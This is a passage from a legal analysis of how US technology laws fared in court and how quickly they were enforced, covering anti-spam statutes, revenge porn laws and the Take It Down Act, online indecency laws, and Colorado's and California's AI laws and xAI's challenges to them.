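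According to Stanford's internet law centre (Stanford CIS, 2008), Virginia's Court of Appeals upheld Jaynes's conviction in 2006, treating the law as a ban on lying in order to trespass on someone else's servers. In February 2008 the Virginia Supreme Court also upheld it, by four votes to three. Katz Justice's *Four of seven Virginia Supreme Court judges uphold First Amendment violative criminal* quotes the majority's reasoning that Jaynes could not raise a free speech objection because his own messages were misleading advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect. Two months later the court agreed to rehear the case, and in September it threw out the conviction.

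Normally a defendant can challenge a law only for violating his own rights. Under an exception for free speech cases called overbreadth, he can have a whole law struck down if it punishes a substantial amount of other people's protected speech, even if his own speech was not protected. In *Jeremy Jaynes v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (2008), the Virginia Supreme Court held that state courts had to allow overbreadth arguments.

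The judges then noted that an email needs a sender's internet address and domain name, which anyone can trace through public records to the person who registered them. They concluded that a person who wants to send email anonymously has to enter false information, so Virginia had in effect banned anonymous bulk email. US Supreme Court precedent strongly protects anonymous political and religious speech. Virginia's law covered all unsolicited bulk email, while many other states had regulated only commercial messages. The judges pointed out that it would have been illegal to send the Federalist Papers, which were published under the name Publius, by bulk email.

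Virginia's lawyers asked the court to save the law by reading it as excluding non-commercial messages that were otherwise lawful. The judges refused, saying that this would amount to rewriting it. A commercial spammer's conviction was therefore overturned because the law also covered speakers whom the legislature had apparently never meant to punish. Adding the word "commercial" to the law would probably have avoided the problem.

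Jaynes had also argued that the law was too vague and that it burdened interstate commerce. The judges rejected both arguments in February, and the Virginia Supreme Court's order granting the rehearing, *Jaynes v. Commonwealth* (2008), did not reopen them. Vagueness arguments against the federal Act failed as well. In *United States v. Twombly* (2007), a federal trial judge in California rejected the claim that its criminal provisions were unclear about what counts as falsified information. The Ninth Circuit took the same view in *United States v. Kilbride* (2009), which grew out of charges over obscene spam announced in the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Indicted, Fourth Pleads Guilty* (2005). The federal crimes apply only to commercial email, so they did not threaten anonymous political speech as Virginia's law did.

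Both laws faced constitutional challenges. For a forecaster, the legal grounds are more informative than whether a law was challenged, because all of the vagueness claims failed and the one successful argument depended on how many kinds of speech the law covered.

### Who could sue, and what states could still do

The Act's private right of action covered only a "provider of Internet access service" that had been "adversely affected" by a violation, but such a provider could claim up to $300 per message in the worst cases. Congress left out ordinary recipients partly because it feared opportunistic lawsuits. At a hearing in May 2004, Senator John McCain said that wider rights to sue would mostly create costs for legitimate businesses. However, the Act did not define "adversely affected", and it defined a provider loosely enough that trial courts let Facebook and MySpace sue.

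James Gordon rented server space from the web host GoDaddy, set up email accounts for himself and about six friends and relatives, and signed the addresses up to between 100 and 150 mailing lists. He then sued companies that emailed those addresses, and his only income came from settling such cases. In a case against the marketing company Virtumundo, he asked for more than $10 million over 7,890 emails.

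The Ninth Circuit ruled against Gordon in *Gordon v. Virtumundo, Inc.* in August 2009, more than five and a half years after the Act took effect. The judges held that creating accounts on another company's servers did not make him a provider, but they declined to set out a general test, so the limits of the term stayed open. They also required the kind of harm that internet companies suffer, such as crashed servers or the cost of extra equipment and staff, with some meaningful link to spam. Annoyance and the normal cost of handling email were not enough. Gordon had made no serious attempt to block the messages and had collected them so that he could sue. The judges added that courts might presume harm when a well-known provider sued, so the ruling mainly affected small plaintiffs.

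Gordon had also sued under Washington State's email law, arguing that Virtumundo's "from" lines did not clearly identify it as the sender. Hogan Lovells' *Ninth Circuit Rules on CAN-SPAM Standing Requirements* explains that the judges held this fell short of "falsity or deception", the only kind of state claim that the federal Act allows. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Limits Standing Under CAN-SPAM Act, Preempts Washington Anti-Spam Statute* (2009) notes that the federal appeals court in Richmond had read the phrase the same way in 2006, in *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics*. Both courts limited it to traditional wrongs such as fraud, excluding minor errors and omissions. In the states under those two courts, legislatures could still punish deceptive spam, but they could no longer hold honest marketers to stricter labelling rules than Congress had set.

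## Revenge porn laws and the Take It Down Act

Revenge porn laws make it a crime to share someone's nude or sexual images without their consent. Like Virginia's spam law, they punish people for what they send, and defendants have challenged them with the same overbreadth argument that freed Jeremy Jaynes, but with much less success. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) counted six state high courts that had upheld such laws against free speech challenges and named none that had struck one down.

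The states passed these laws quickly, mostly from about 2013 onwards. The National Association of Attorneys General at one point counted them in 48 states, the District of Columbia and Guam. By October 2025 every state had one, according to a Colorado Supreme Court opinion quoted on The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog. The state laws are an unusually good reference class because some fifty legislatures addressed the same conduct and faced the same constitutional objection.

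### Losing first and winning later

Vermont's Supreme Court ruled first. According to Justia's *Vermont v. VanBuren*, Rebekah VanBuren saw a woman's pictures on the Facebook account of a man named Coon and used that account to post them. The trial court held that the law violated the First Amendment.

On appeal, the justices reasoned that the law did not fall under the First Amendment's exception for obscenity, because governments ban obscenity to shield the people who see it, whereas this law shielded the people in the pictures. They also declined to create a new exception for extreme invasions of privacy, so they applied strict scrutiny, the demanding test for laws that single out speech for its content. The court upheld the law by four votes to one, Courthouse News reported. Justice Marilyn Skogland dissented because she did not think the state should protect people from their own folly.

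In *State v. VanBuren*, the Vermont Supreme Court upheld the law but narrowed it. The justices interpreted it as covering only people who knew that the person depicted had not consented, and they required prosecutors to prove that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy. VanBuren argued that the woman had sent Coon the pictures without any promise that he would keep them private. The justices agreed that the state's evidence on privacy fell short, and the state lost the case.

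A Minnesota trial judge allowed a felony charge against a defendant named Casillas, reasoning that the state's revenge porn law covered only obscene speech. The state's Court of Appeals disagreed in 2019 and struck the law down as overbroad. The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed on 30 December 2020, holding that the law satisfied strict scrutiny, according to Justia's *State v. Casillas*. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021.

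Texas took longer. The Texas Tribune (2018) reported that an appeals court in Tyler struck down the state's 2015 law in April 2018 and asked a lower court to dismiss the charges against a man awaiting trial. The state's highest criminal court overturned that ruling on 26 May 2021, according to the Texas Tribune (2021). For about three of the law's first six years, the leading decision held it unconstitutional.

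An Indiana trial judge also dismissed a charge on free speech grounds, and the state appealed directly to the Indiana Supreme Court. The defendant, Katz, relied on the appeals court rulings from Minnesota and Texas. Higher courts had reversed both by the time the Indiana court decided *State v. Katz* (2022), which upheld the law as narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

In all four states, the highest court upheld the law after a lower court had ruled against it, so a forecaster who treated the lower court's decision as final would have been wrong each time. Lower courts probably rule against these laws less often than the four cases suggest, since a state has most reason to appeal when it has lost.

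The laws' six wins in six high-court cases are weaker evidence than they appear. If each law had had a four in ten chance of being struck down, all six would still have survived about one time in twenty. The decisions also weren't independent, because later courts could read the earlier opinions. According to the Congressional Research Service, one of the six opinions is not binding as precedent.

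### What kept the laws within bounds

Most of the six courts applied strict scrutiny, and the laws they upheld shared several limits. Prosecutors had to prove that the defendant acted knowingly or with a specific intent, and the image had to show an identifiable person. The laws also made exceptions for matters of public concern and for images in which an adult had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

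Each limit addresses a free speech objection. The intent requirement protects people who share a picture without realising it is private. The person shown must be identifiable, so the law protects individuals rather than banning nudity in general. The exception for public concern allows reporting on matters such as a politician's misconduct.

Legislatures wrote many of these limits themselves. According to the state courts' digest, Case Clips (2022), Indiana's statute applies to a person who knows or reasonably should know that the person depicted does not consent. Minnesota's has a similar requirement. Simple Justice's *Minnesota Upholds Revenge Porn Statute, Overbreadth Be Damned* (2021) called the Casillas decision "curious and troubling" but conceded that the statute was fairly well limited compared with others. In Vermont, judges specified what a defendant had to know, a smaller change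 than the one Virginia's judges had refused to make to the spam law.

These limits do not protect every sympathetic defendant. In *People v. Austin*, the defendant's lawyers argued that Illinois's law would have covered her even if she had shown the images of her fiancé's infidelity only to her mother, a therapist or a member of the clergy (The Washington Times, 2020). The state's supreme court upheld the law anyway.

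With AI, it matters more whether the person in a picture is real. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects possessing, in one's own home, AI-generated sexual images of children if no real child appears in them (Cole, 2026, *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). The defendant still faces charges for producing and distributing such images. The ruling concerned possession, not publication, but it suggests that laws on fake images are more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge when they protect a real person.

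### What the federal Act forbids and requires

State laws written for authentic images left a gap once anyone could generate convincing fakes. In the Colorado case, a young teenager was accused of using an AI tool to combine classmates' real faces with computer-generated nude bodies. The court held that the state's older law on sexual images of children did not cover these images, and noted that many other states' laws had the same gap.

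President Trump signed the federal Take It Down Act on 19 May 2025, and its criminal offences took effect that day. Online platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing images on request.

The criminal part contains seven offences, which separate adults from minors, authentic images from "digital forgeries", and publication from threats to publish. To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that:

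- the defendant knowingly published it online and the person in it is identifiable;
- the person did not consent to its publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
- it is not a matter of public concern; and
- the defendant intended to cause harm or did cause it.

For an authentic image, a privacy test replaces the consent test. The defendant must have known, or had reason to know, that the person expected privacy when the image was made or obtained. The offences involving minors omit the consent and public concern tests but require an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse someone sexually. Publication carries up to two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Congress in effect wrote into the Act the limits that state courts had relied on.

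The platform rules cover websites and apps that mainly host user content or regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. They exempt email and broadband providers. A victim sends a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that its publication was not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The FTC enforces these duties. A platform is not liable for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

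The Congressional Research Service identified several questions that courts will have to answer, including what "publish" means, since the Act does not define it. In ordinary usage, sending a picture to one person is not publishing it, and the rule of lenity would support that reading. However, one federal court, applying a different part of the same communications law, treated publishing as including private messages on Twitter. On the narrower reading, a person who sent a fake nude to a victim's employer might escape the publication offence.

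Another question is whether platforms must remove deepfakes at all. The criminal provisions name "intimate visual depictions" and "digital forgeries" separately, while the removal rules mention only intimate visual depictions. A court might infer that Congress left forgeries out of the removal rules. But the Act also defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, which suggests that the removal rules do cover forgeries.

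Platforms might also rely on Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online services from many claims over what their users post. The Take It Down Act does not mention Section 230, so if a platform raised this defence, the FTC might have to argue that the newer law implicitly overrides the older one. Section 230 does not protect platforms against federal criminal charges.

### The first defendants

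The first person convicted under the Act, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, was already known to the police when it became law. He harassed at least six women from December 2024 to June 2025, using real and AI-generated nude images. He sent one woman's co-workers videos that appeared to show her having sex with her father. Local police charged him with misdemeanours in January 2025, but he continued after his release.

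Police arrested Strahler again on 12 June 2025, and federal prosecutors filed charges on 23 June, 35 days after the Act took effect, according to A&E Crime + Investigation's *An Ohio Man Was the First to Be Convicted*. That account does not specify whether those first charges included the new offence. Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, found it in the later grand jury indictment, alongside cyberstalking and a charge over sexual images of children. Prosecutors must have charged it before 7 April 2026, when Strahler pleaded guilty, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. The Act was therefore first enforced between 35 and 323 days after it took effect, and the shorter figure is plausible but not certain.

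Prosecutors could charge Strahler under the Act only for what he published after it took effect, about three and a half weeks before his arrest. If he had stopped that April, they could not have used it.

A judge sentenced him to 15 years in September 2026. The Act can account for at most two of those years, because the indictment charged him with publishing forgeries of adults. The rest came from older offences, much as in Alan Ralsky's spam case. The new offence still filled a gap in Ohio, which had no law aimed specifically at deepfakes.

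The next cases came almost a year after the first federal charges against Strahler. On 20 May 2026, prosecutors in Brooklyn unsealed complaints against Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez, according to the Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*. They accused Shannon of posting at least 360 albums of deepfake pornography showing about 90 women, and Hernandez of posting about 113 albums showing about 50. Both totals start from the day the Act took effect. Each man faces up to two years in prison if convicted. As of July 2026, Beck counted three criminal defendants under the Act.

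The Act also allows the government to seize property used in the crime. In June 2026 federal agents seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of fake sexual images of famous women. The Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* called this the first domain seizure under the Act. To approve the seizure, a judge had to find only probable cause, a much lower standard than a conviction requires.

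Prosecutors still use older laws against similar conduct. Federal prosecutors in Georgia charged a New York man with cyberstalking over AI-generated nude images, according to the Justice Department. Counting only Take It Down Act cases would therefore understate the government's enforcement against deepfakes. Most offenders may never face a federal case. Adam Scott Wandt of John Jay College told A&E that the behaviour was too widespread for federal prosecutors to pursue every case and that the main need was for state laws.

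### Warnings but no platform case

Before the platform deadline, the FTC sent letters to at least 15 companies, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* lists Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X among the recipients. On 19 May 2026 the agency opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignored removal requests or had no process for receiving them.

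A day later the FTC warned 12 "nudify" sites, which use AI to make clothed people in photographs appear naked. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reported that the sites risked penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In its template letter, the FTC said it had made no formal determination that the recipient had broken the law.

In late September the FTC was still explaining how to report platforms, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). By 5 December, 200 days after the removal duties began, it had apparently announced no complaint or fine under them. The FTC took only 113 days to file its first CAN-SPAM case, but it already had long experience with spammers. A removal case also requires a victim to send a valid request and the platform to miss the deadline, so the FTC depends on people to complain.

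The FTC already had some experience with sexual content online before the platform duties began. In September 2025, it settled with Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, over claims that the company had done little to block child sexual abuse material. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025) warned that the settlement could undermine criminal prosecutions. The case shows that the agency can sometimes pursue a platform without the new Act.

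| Part of the Act | Effective date | First enforcement | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal offences | 19 May 2025 | Charge against Strahler | 35 days if the first federal charges included the new offence; otherwise under 323 |
| Platform duties | 19 May 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | More than 200 days |

The second row is a censored observation. Counting warning letters as enforcement would give it a wait of one day and make the platform duties appear to have been enforced sooner than the rest of the Act.

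### How far the state rulings protect the Act

The state rulings are good evidence that the Act's criminal offences would survive a free speech challenge, because Congress used most of the same limits as the state laws. Because Strahler pleaded guilty, the court did not have to decide at trial what the new offence covers. Shannon or Hernandez could still contest its scope.

The removal duty is harder to forecast because the state laws that the six courts upheld had nothing like it. A platform must act within 48 hours, without a trial to decide whether the image is unlawful. It faces a penalty for leaving up an unlawful image but is immune if it removes a lawful one in good faith, so its safest course is to delete whatever anyone complains about. Critics object that the Act gives the person who posted a lawful image no way to contest its removal. The Congressional Research Service suggested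 that judges would look instead to cases on state social media laws, where governments have been less successful and courts have blocked several laws.

A newer Minnesota law, a ban on "nudification" technology, raises a similar problem. In July 2026 xAI sued to block it, after users had asked the company's chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. Masnick (2026) had no sympathy for such apps or for Elon Musk, but considered the ban far too broad and clearly unconstitutional. Casillas may not help the state much, because the law upheld in that case punished people who shared an image of a real person without consent, while the new one targets the tool that makes the image.

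## Laws blocked or repealed before they were used

Prosecutors were already using the spam and revenge porn laws when judges first considered whether those laws were constitutional. With some other technology laws, the people who would have had to obey them sued before anyone enforced them, and several of those laws never led to a charge or a fine.

### Two federal laws on online indecency

President Bill Clinton signed the Communications Decency Act on 8 February 1996. The act set a penalty of up to two years in prison for anyone who knowingly sent "indecent" material online to a person under 18, or who displayed "patently offensive" material where a minor could see it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and 19 other plaintiffs sued in Philadelphia the same day. Seven days later, a judge temporarily blocked the ban on indecent messages with an emergency restraining order because he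 thought "indecent" was too vague for a criminal law. A three-judge panel issued a preliminary injunction 124 days after the signing that also covered the ban on displays.

In *Reno v. ACLU*, decided on 26 June 1997, the Supreme Court agreed with the panel. Website owners had no practical way of knowing who was a minor, so they could obey the law only by withholding material that adults had a right to see. The Act did not define its key terms, and it made no exception for material of serious value. The justices also thought that parents could use filtering software instead. The case took 504 days from the Act's signing, which is fast, but Congress had provided in the Act for appeals to go straight to the Supreme Court.

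The ruling left in place the legislation's ban on obscene messages. It also left in place Section 230, which shields online services from liability, because nobody had challenged it.

Congress tried again with the Child Online Protection Act, which Clinton signed on 21 October 1998. It covered only commercial websites, borrowed its definition of material "harmful to minors" from the Supreme Court's obscenity cases, and cut the maximum prison term to six months. The ACLU sued the next day. A judge issued a restraining order 29 days after the signing, just before the law was due to take effect, and a preliminary injunction 103 days after the signing.

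The case then went to the Supreme Court and back twice. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the justices voted five to four to keep the injunction, again because filters might protect children while restricting adults' speech less. They sent the case back for a trial because the evidence about filters was five years old by then. The trial judge blocked the law permanently in March 2007, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the government's final appeal on 21 January 2009. The government defended the law for more than ten years without being able to prosecute anyone under it.

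Limiting the law to commercial websites did not save it, although a similar limit would probably have saved Virginia's spam law. The judges objected to the burden on adults who wanted to see the material Congress was targeting, and changing which speakers the law covered could not remove that burden.

These rulings may also be a poor guide to similar laws today. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The majority applied a more lenient test than the Court used in 2004 and noted how much the internet had changed since the 1990s.

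### California's design code and its election deepfake laws

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, signed on 15 September 2022, applied to online services that children were likely to use. Before launching a feature, a company had to assess whether its design could harm children and write a plan to reduce the risks. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued on 14 December 2022, more than 18 months before the law was due to take effect. A federal judge blocked the law on 18 September 2023.

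In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld only part of that injunction. The judges thought the risk assessments probably violated the First Amendment because a company had to give its opinion on whether children might see harmful content and then act on it, which in their view turned private companies into censors for the state. They lifted the rest of the injunction because the trial judge had not studied the law's other duties closely enough. She blocked the whole law again in March 2025, and California appealed again.

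The legislature then replaced the law with AB 226, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, almost four years after the original. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the new rules as similar but stricter. The state apparently never brought a case under the first version.

The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result less than three weeks after its design code ruling, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which concerned a California law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges again objected that the state was compelling companies to take positions on contested subjects rather than to disclose plain facts.

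A court blocked almost all of AB 2839, one of California's election deepfake laws, 15 days after Governor Newsom signed it. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a parody campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her. Newsom said such videos should be illegal, and on 17 September he signed AB 2839, which took effect immediately. It banned maliciously distributing deceptive altered media about candidates close to an election, and it required labels on satire. Kohls sued the same day. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez called most of the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and he struck it down in August 2025.

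Mendez also ruled against a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label the same videos. He relied on different legal grounds for this ruling, citing Section 230, which overrides conflicting state laws.

Like the revenge porn laws that survived, the election laws concerned real people, but they restricted speech about candidates, which the First Amendment protects most strongly.

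### How Moody raised the bar

The Ninth Circuit cancelled most of the first design code injunction because of *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided on 1 July 2024. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or rank users' posts. Industry groups sued within two weeks of each law's signing, and trial judges blocked both laws. The appeals court in Atlanta largely agreed with the Florida judge, while the one in New Orleans sided with Texas.

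All nine justices agreed to send both cases back because neither appeals court had properly treated them as facial challenges. In free speech cases, courts decide such challenges with the overbreadth test that Jeremy Jaynes won with in Virginia, which weighs a law's unconstitutional uses against its legitimate ones. Under Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion, a court must first work out everything the law covers, including which companies and which of their services, and then decide how many of those uses violate the Constitution. Both sides in *Moody* had argued mainly about Facebook's news feed and YouTube's home page. Nobody had examined private messages and other services, which the laws might also have covered.

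The requirement adds cost and delay, because a company that wants to defeat a whole law must now produce evidence about businesses unlike its own. The company can avoid this by bringing an as-applied challenge.

*Moody* made facial challenges harder to win, but some have still succeeded. In April 2025 the New Orleans court cancelled an injunction against Mississippi's law on children's social media accounts, and that September the Ninth Circuit refused to block most of a California law on "addictive" feeds. But in the spring of 2025, trial judges in Arkansas and Ohio permanently blocked those states' laws on minors' accounts.

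### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, was the first broad state law on discrimination by AI systems. It covered systems that play a substantial part in "consequential decisions" such as hiring, lending, housing and school admissions. It required companies that build or use these systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of race, sex, age or a similar characteristic.

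When Polis signed the bill, he issued a statement of his "reservations" about its effect on innovation, according to the radio station KUNC (2026). He and several other leading Colorado Democrats then pressed for a delay. In 2025 the legislature could not agree on substantive changes, so it moved the effective date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026.

xAI sued on 9 April 2026, 82 days before the new date. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) sets out its four main arguments:

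- Free speech: xAI would have to retrain or constrain its chatbot, Grok, until its answers matched the state's view of fairness, and the disclosure rules would compel it to speak.
- Interstate commerce: the law applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the company had built it, so xAI might have to change Grok for the whole country.
- Vagueness: terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk artificial intelligence system" gave companies no fair notice and left the Attorney General too much discretion.
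- Equal protection: the law exempted systems used to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and so wrote racial classifications into law.

The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state's AI rules according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Its only legal argument was equal protection. It claimed that companies facing liability for statistical gaps between groups would close them by adjusting their models by race and sex, and that this would be deliberate discrimination in hiring or admissions, where one applicant's gain is another's loss. The department also objected to the exemption for diversity. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) criticized laws that "infect" AI products with "woke DEI ideology".

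Colorado could have answered that its law added precautions against discrimination that other laws already banned, because the law's definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. It could also have pointed out that federal employment law has allowed claims over unjustified statistical gaps since *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. If the department's theory is right, it threatens much more than AI laws. Barnes & Thornburg noted that it could also limit what federal agencies may require.

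But the state never made these arguments in court. Its Attorney General, Phil Weiser, had joined Polis in warning about a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). Weiser agreed to a pause on the day the Justice Department joined the case. A magistrate judge approved it on 27 April in a short order, reproduced in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, because it would save everyone the cost of litigation and would not harm xAI. He did not consider whether the law was constitutional.

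Some descriptions of the order are misleading. An article from WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, called the case the department's first win against a state AI law and said the court had fully blocked enforcement. Cooper and colleagues described the pause as protecting xAI, but the order stops the state from enforcing the law against anyone, or opening an investigation, until 14 days after a ruling on an injunction that xAI has not yet requested. It also covers any replacement law that Colorado passed in the same legislative session.

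### What replaced it

Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the old law was due to take effect. The lawsuit probably hurried them, but the bill's content followed recommendations from a working group that Polis had set up the previous autumn, months before xAI sued.

McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* compares the old duties with the new.

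| Subject | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | No such duty |
| Impact assessments | Required | Dropped |
| Disclosures to the Attorney General | Required | Dropped |
| Information that developers give to business users | Included evaluation methods, safeguards and discrimination risks | Intended uses, categories of training data, limitations, instructions for use |
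| Telling people about AI | Whenever they interact with an AI system | Only when it is used in a consequential decision |
| After a decision against someone | Detailed account of the AI's contribution, reasons and data sources | Plain description of its role within 30 days |
| Effective date | 30 June 2026, after one delay | 1 January 2027 |

People affected by a decision can still correct their data and ask for human review. The new law has a 60-day cure period for its first three years. The legislature dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, which was the provision that xAI and the Justice Department had attacked most directly. The remaining duties are mostly about disclosure, so a new challenge would probably be based on compelled speech.

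The court's order makes an early case under the new law unlikely. Weiser must finish the detailed rules by 1 January 2027, and xAI then has 28 days to request an injunction. In xAI's California case, the judge took 47 days to rule on a similar request. At that speed, a Colorado ruling would come in mid-March, and the state could act only on violations after the end of that month. With the cure period, the first suit could not come before about the end of May 2027, even if the state won every step. Business groups have also been pressing Weiser for more time, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

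A law can be narrowed before it takes effect, as Colorado's AI law was. The legislature dropped the law's central duty within two years of passing it, whereas the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was almost 25 years old when a court first narrowed it on constitutional grounds.

### Two judges refuse xAI

xAI did worse where the state fought back. Its first defeat came in the suit over AB 2013, California's law on training data, which requires public summaries covering 12 topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI posted a brief summary the day after it sued.

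Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Before considering xAI's claims, he accepted that the company could sue without waiting for enforcement, because it did not want to disclose more and California would not rule out enforcing the law against it.

xAI argued its trade secret claim mostly in hypotheticals. It said that datasets can be valuable secrets, but it didn't show that its own were unusual. On the vagueness claim, he pointed out that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

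Free speech was the closest question. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a law that requires a company to disclose information to the public generally faces strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI products, so he applied a milder test. Under that test, the law must directly advance a substantial state interest and go no further than necessary. He rejected xAI's claim that the summaries would be useless to consumers but found too little evidence on whether the law went too far. He concluded that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, which is less than the likely success required for a preliminary injunction.

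xAI appealed. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* describes a brief that the institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, filed in favour of the law. It argued that courts should be lenient towards rules that give consumers accurate information about products. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The difference between this law and the design code is that one asks mainly for facts and the other asked for opinions about risk, and that difference would matter in any challenge to SB 53.

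A judge twice refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools because xAI had sued late. The company sued on 27 July 2026, almost three months after the law was signed and five days before it took effect. The ban carries penalties of up to $500,000, and xAI says a company can be liable even if it neither knew of nor intended the image. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused a restraining order because the delay suggested that xAI faced no immediate harm. He refused a preliminary injunction on 4 September for much the same reason, and did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI appealed the same day.

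### How soon the suits came

| Law | Days from signing to suit | Days from signing to preliminary injunction | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act | 0 | 124 | Indecency rules struck down in 1997 |
| Child Online Protection Act | 1 | 103 | Permanently blocked; appeals ended in 2009 |
| California design code | 90 | 368 | Repealed and replaced in 2026 |
| California AB 2839 (election deepfakes) | 0 | 15 | Struck down in 2025 |
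| Colorado SB 24-205 | 692 | None; paused by agreement on day 710 | Replaced before it took effect |
| California AB 2013 (training data) | 457 | Refused on day 522 | In force; appeal pending |
| Minnesota nudification ban | Under 90 | Refused after about four months | In force; appeal pending |

The number of days from signing to suit varies widely, mainly because some laws took effect at once and others gave companies months or years to prepare. But every plaintiff sued on or before the law's effective date. A company planning a facial challenge has good reason to sue by then, as xAI found in Minnesota. A quick injunction against a whole law therefore becomes less likely once the law has taken effect without a suit, though a company can still challenge the law later as a defendant.

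Judges blocked four of the seven laws, all on free speech grounds, and refused to block two. Colorado paused its own law. These figures don't measure how often new technology laws are challenged, because the table includes only laws that were challenged. The sample is also too small to give a reliable success rate. However, the two refusals are the only rulings here on laws aimed at AI developers themselves, and neither judge upheld the law on its merits.

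Blocked laws need separate treatment in a table of waiting times. The Child Online Protection Act went ten years without being enforced because prosecutors were forbidden to use it. A forecaster who recorded it as an ordinary censored observation would conclude that prosecutors were slow. It is better to estimate the chance that a law will be blocked first, and then the wait for laws that are not blocked.

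### The executive order and the federal lawsuits

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. It criticised Colorado's by name, saying that it might force AI models to produce false results. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this one told federal agencies to use the powers they already had:

- The Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue over state AI laws.
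- The Commerce Department was to list the most burdensome laws and make states with such laws ineligible for certain broadband funding.
- The FTC was to explain when its authority over deceptive practices overrides state law.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state rules.

The Justice Department created its task force on 9 January 2026. By late June the Commerce Department and the FTC had both missed their March deadlines, WLF reported, and the Federal Communications Commission could not start until Commerce had published its list. In July the administration issued a proposal aimed at state AI laws that again singled out Colorado's. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed that law.

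The department has taken part in at least two court cases, both started by xAI. It became a party to the Colorado case. In Minnesota, it filed a statement of interest on 18 August, which gives the government's views without making it a party. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the department argued that Minnesota's ban reached further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but took no position on the injunction. The department does not appear to have started its own lawsuit against a state over an AI law.

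The Justice Department may find it hard to repeat the way it entered the Colorado case. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government join a private equal protection suit if the Attorney General certifies that the case is of general public importance, and the judge admitted the department on that basis the same day. The department would need another route to challenge laws on catastrophic risk or training data, and would probably have to make arguments about interstate commerce or preemption. Its Colorado complaint did not raise the law's effects on interstate commerce. WLF said the department had relied on a private company to sue and would face greater difficulties alone.

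ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the threat of federal action, six months after the president had warned them against it.

Congress could override state laws far more thoroughly than lawsuits can, but it has struggled to agree. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would have displaced state rules on AI model development for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The draft would have been much more likely to displace a law like SB 53, which regulates developers, than Colorado's, which regulates decisions about jobs and loans. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not serve as a basis for productive talks.

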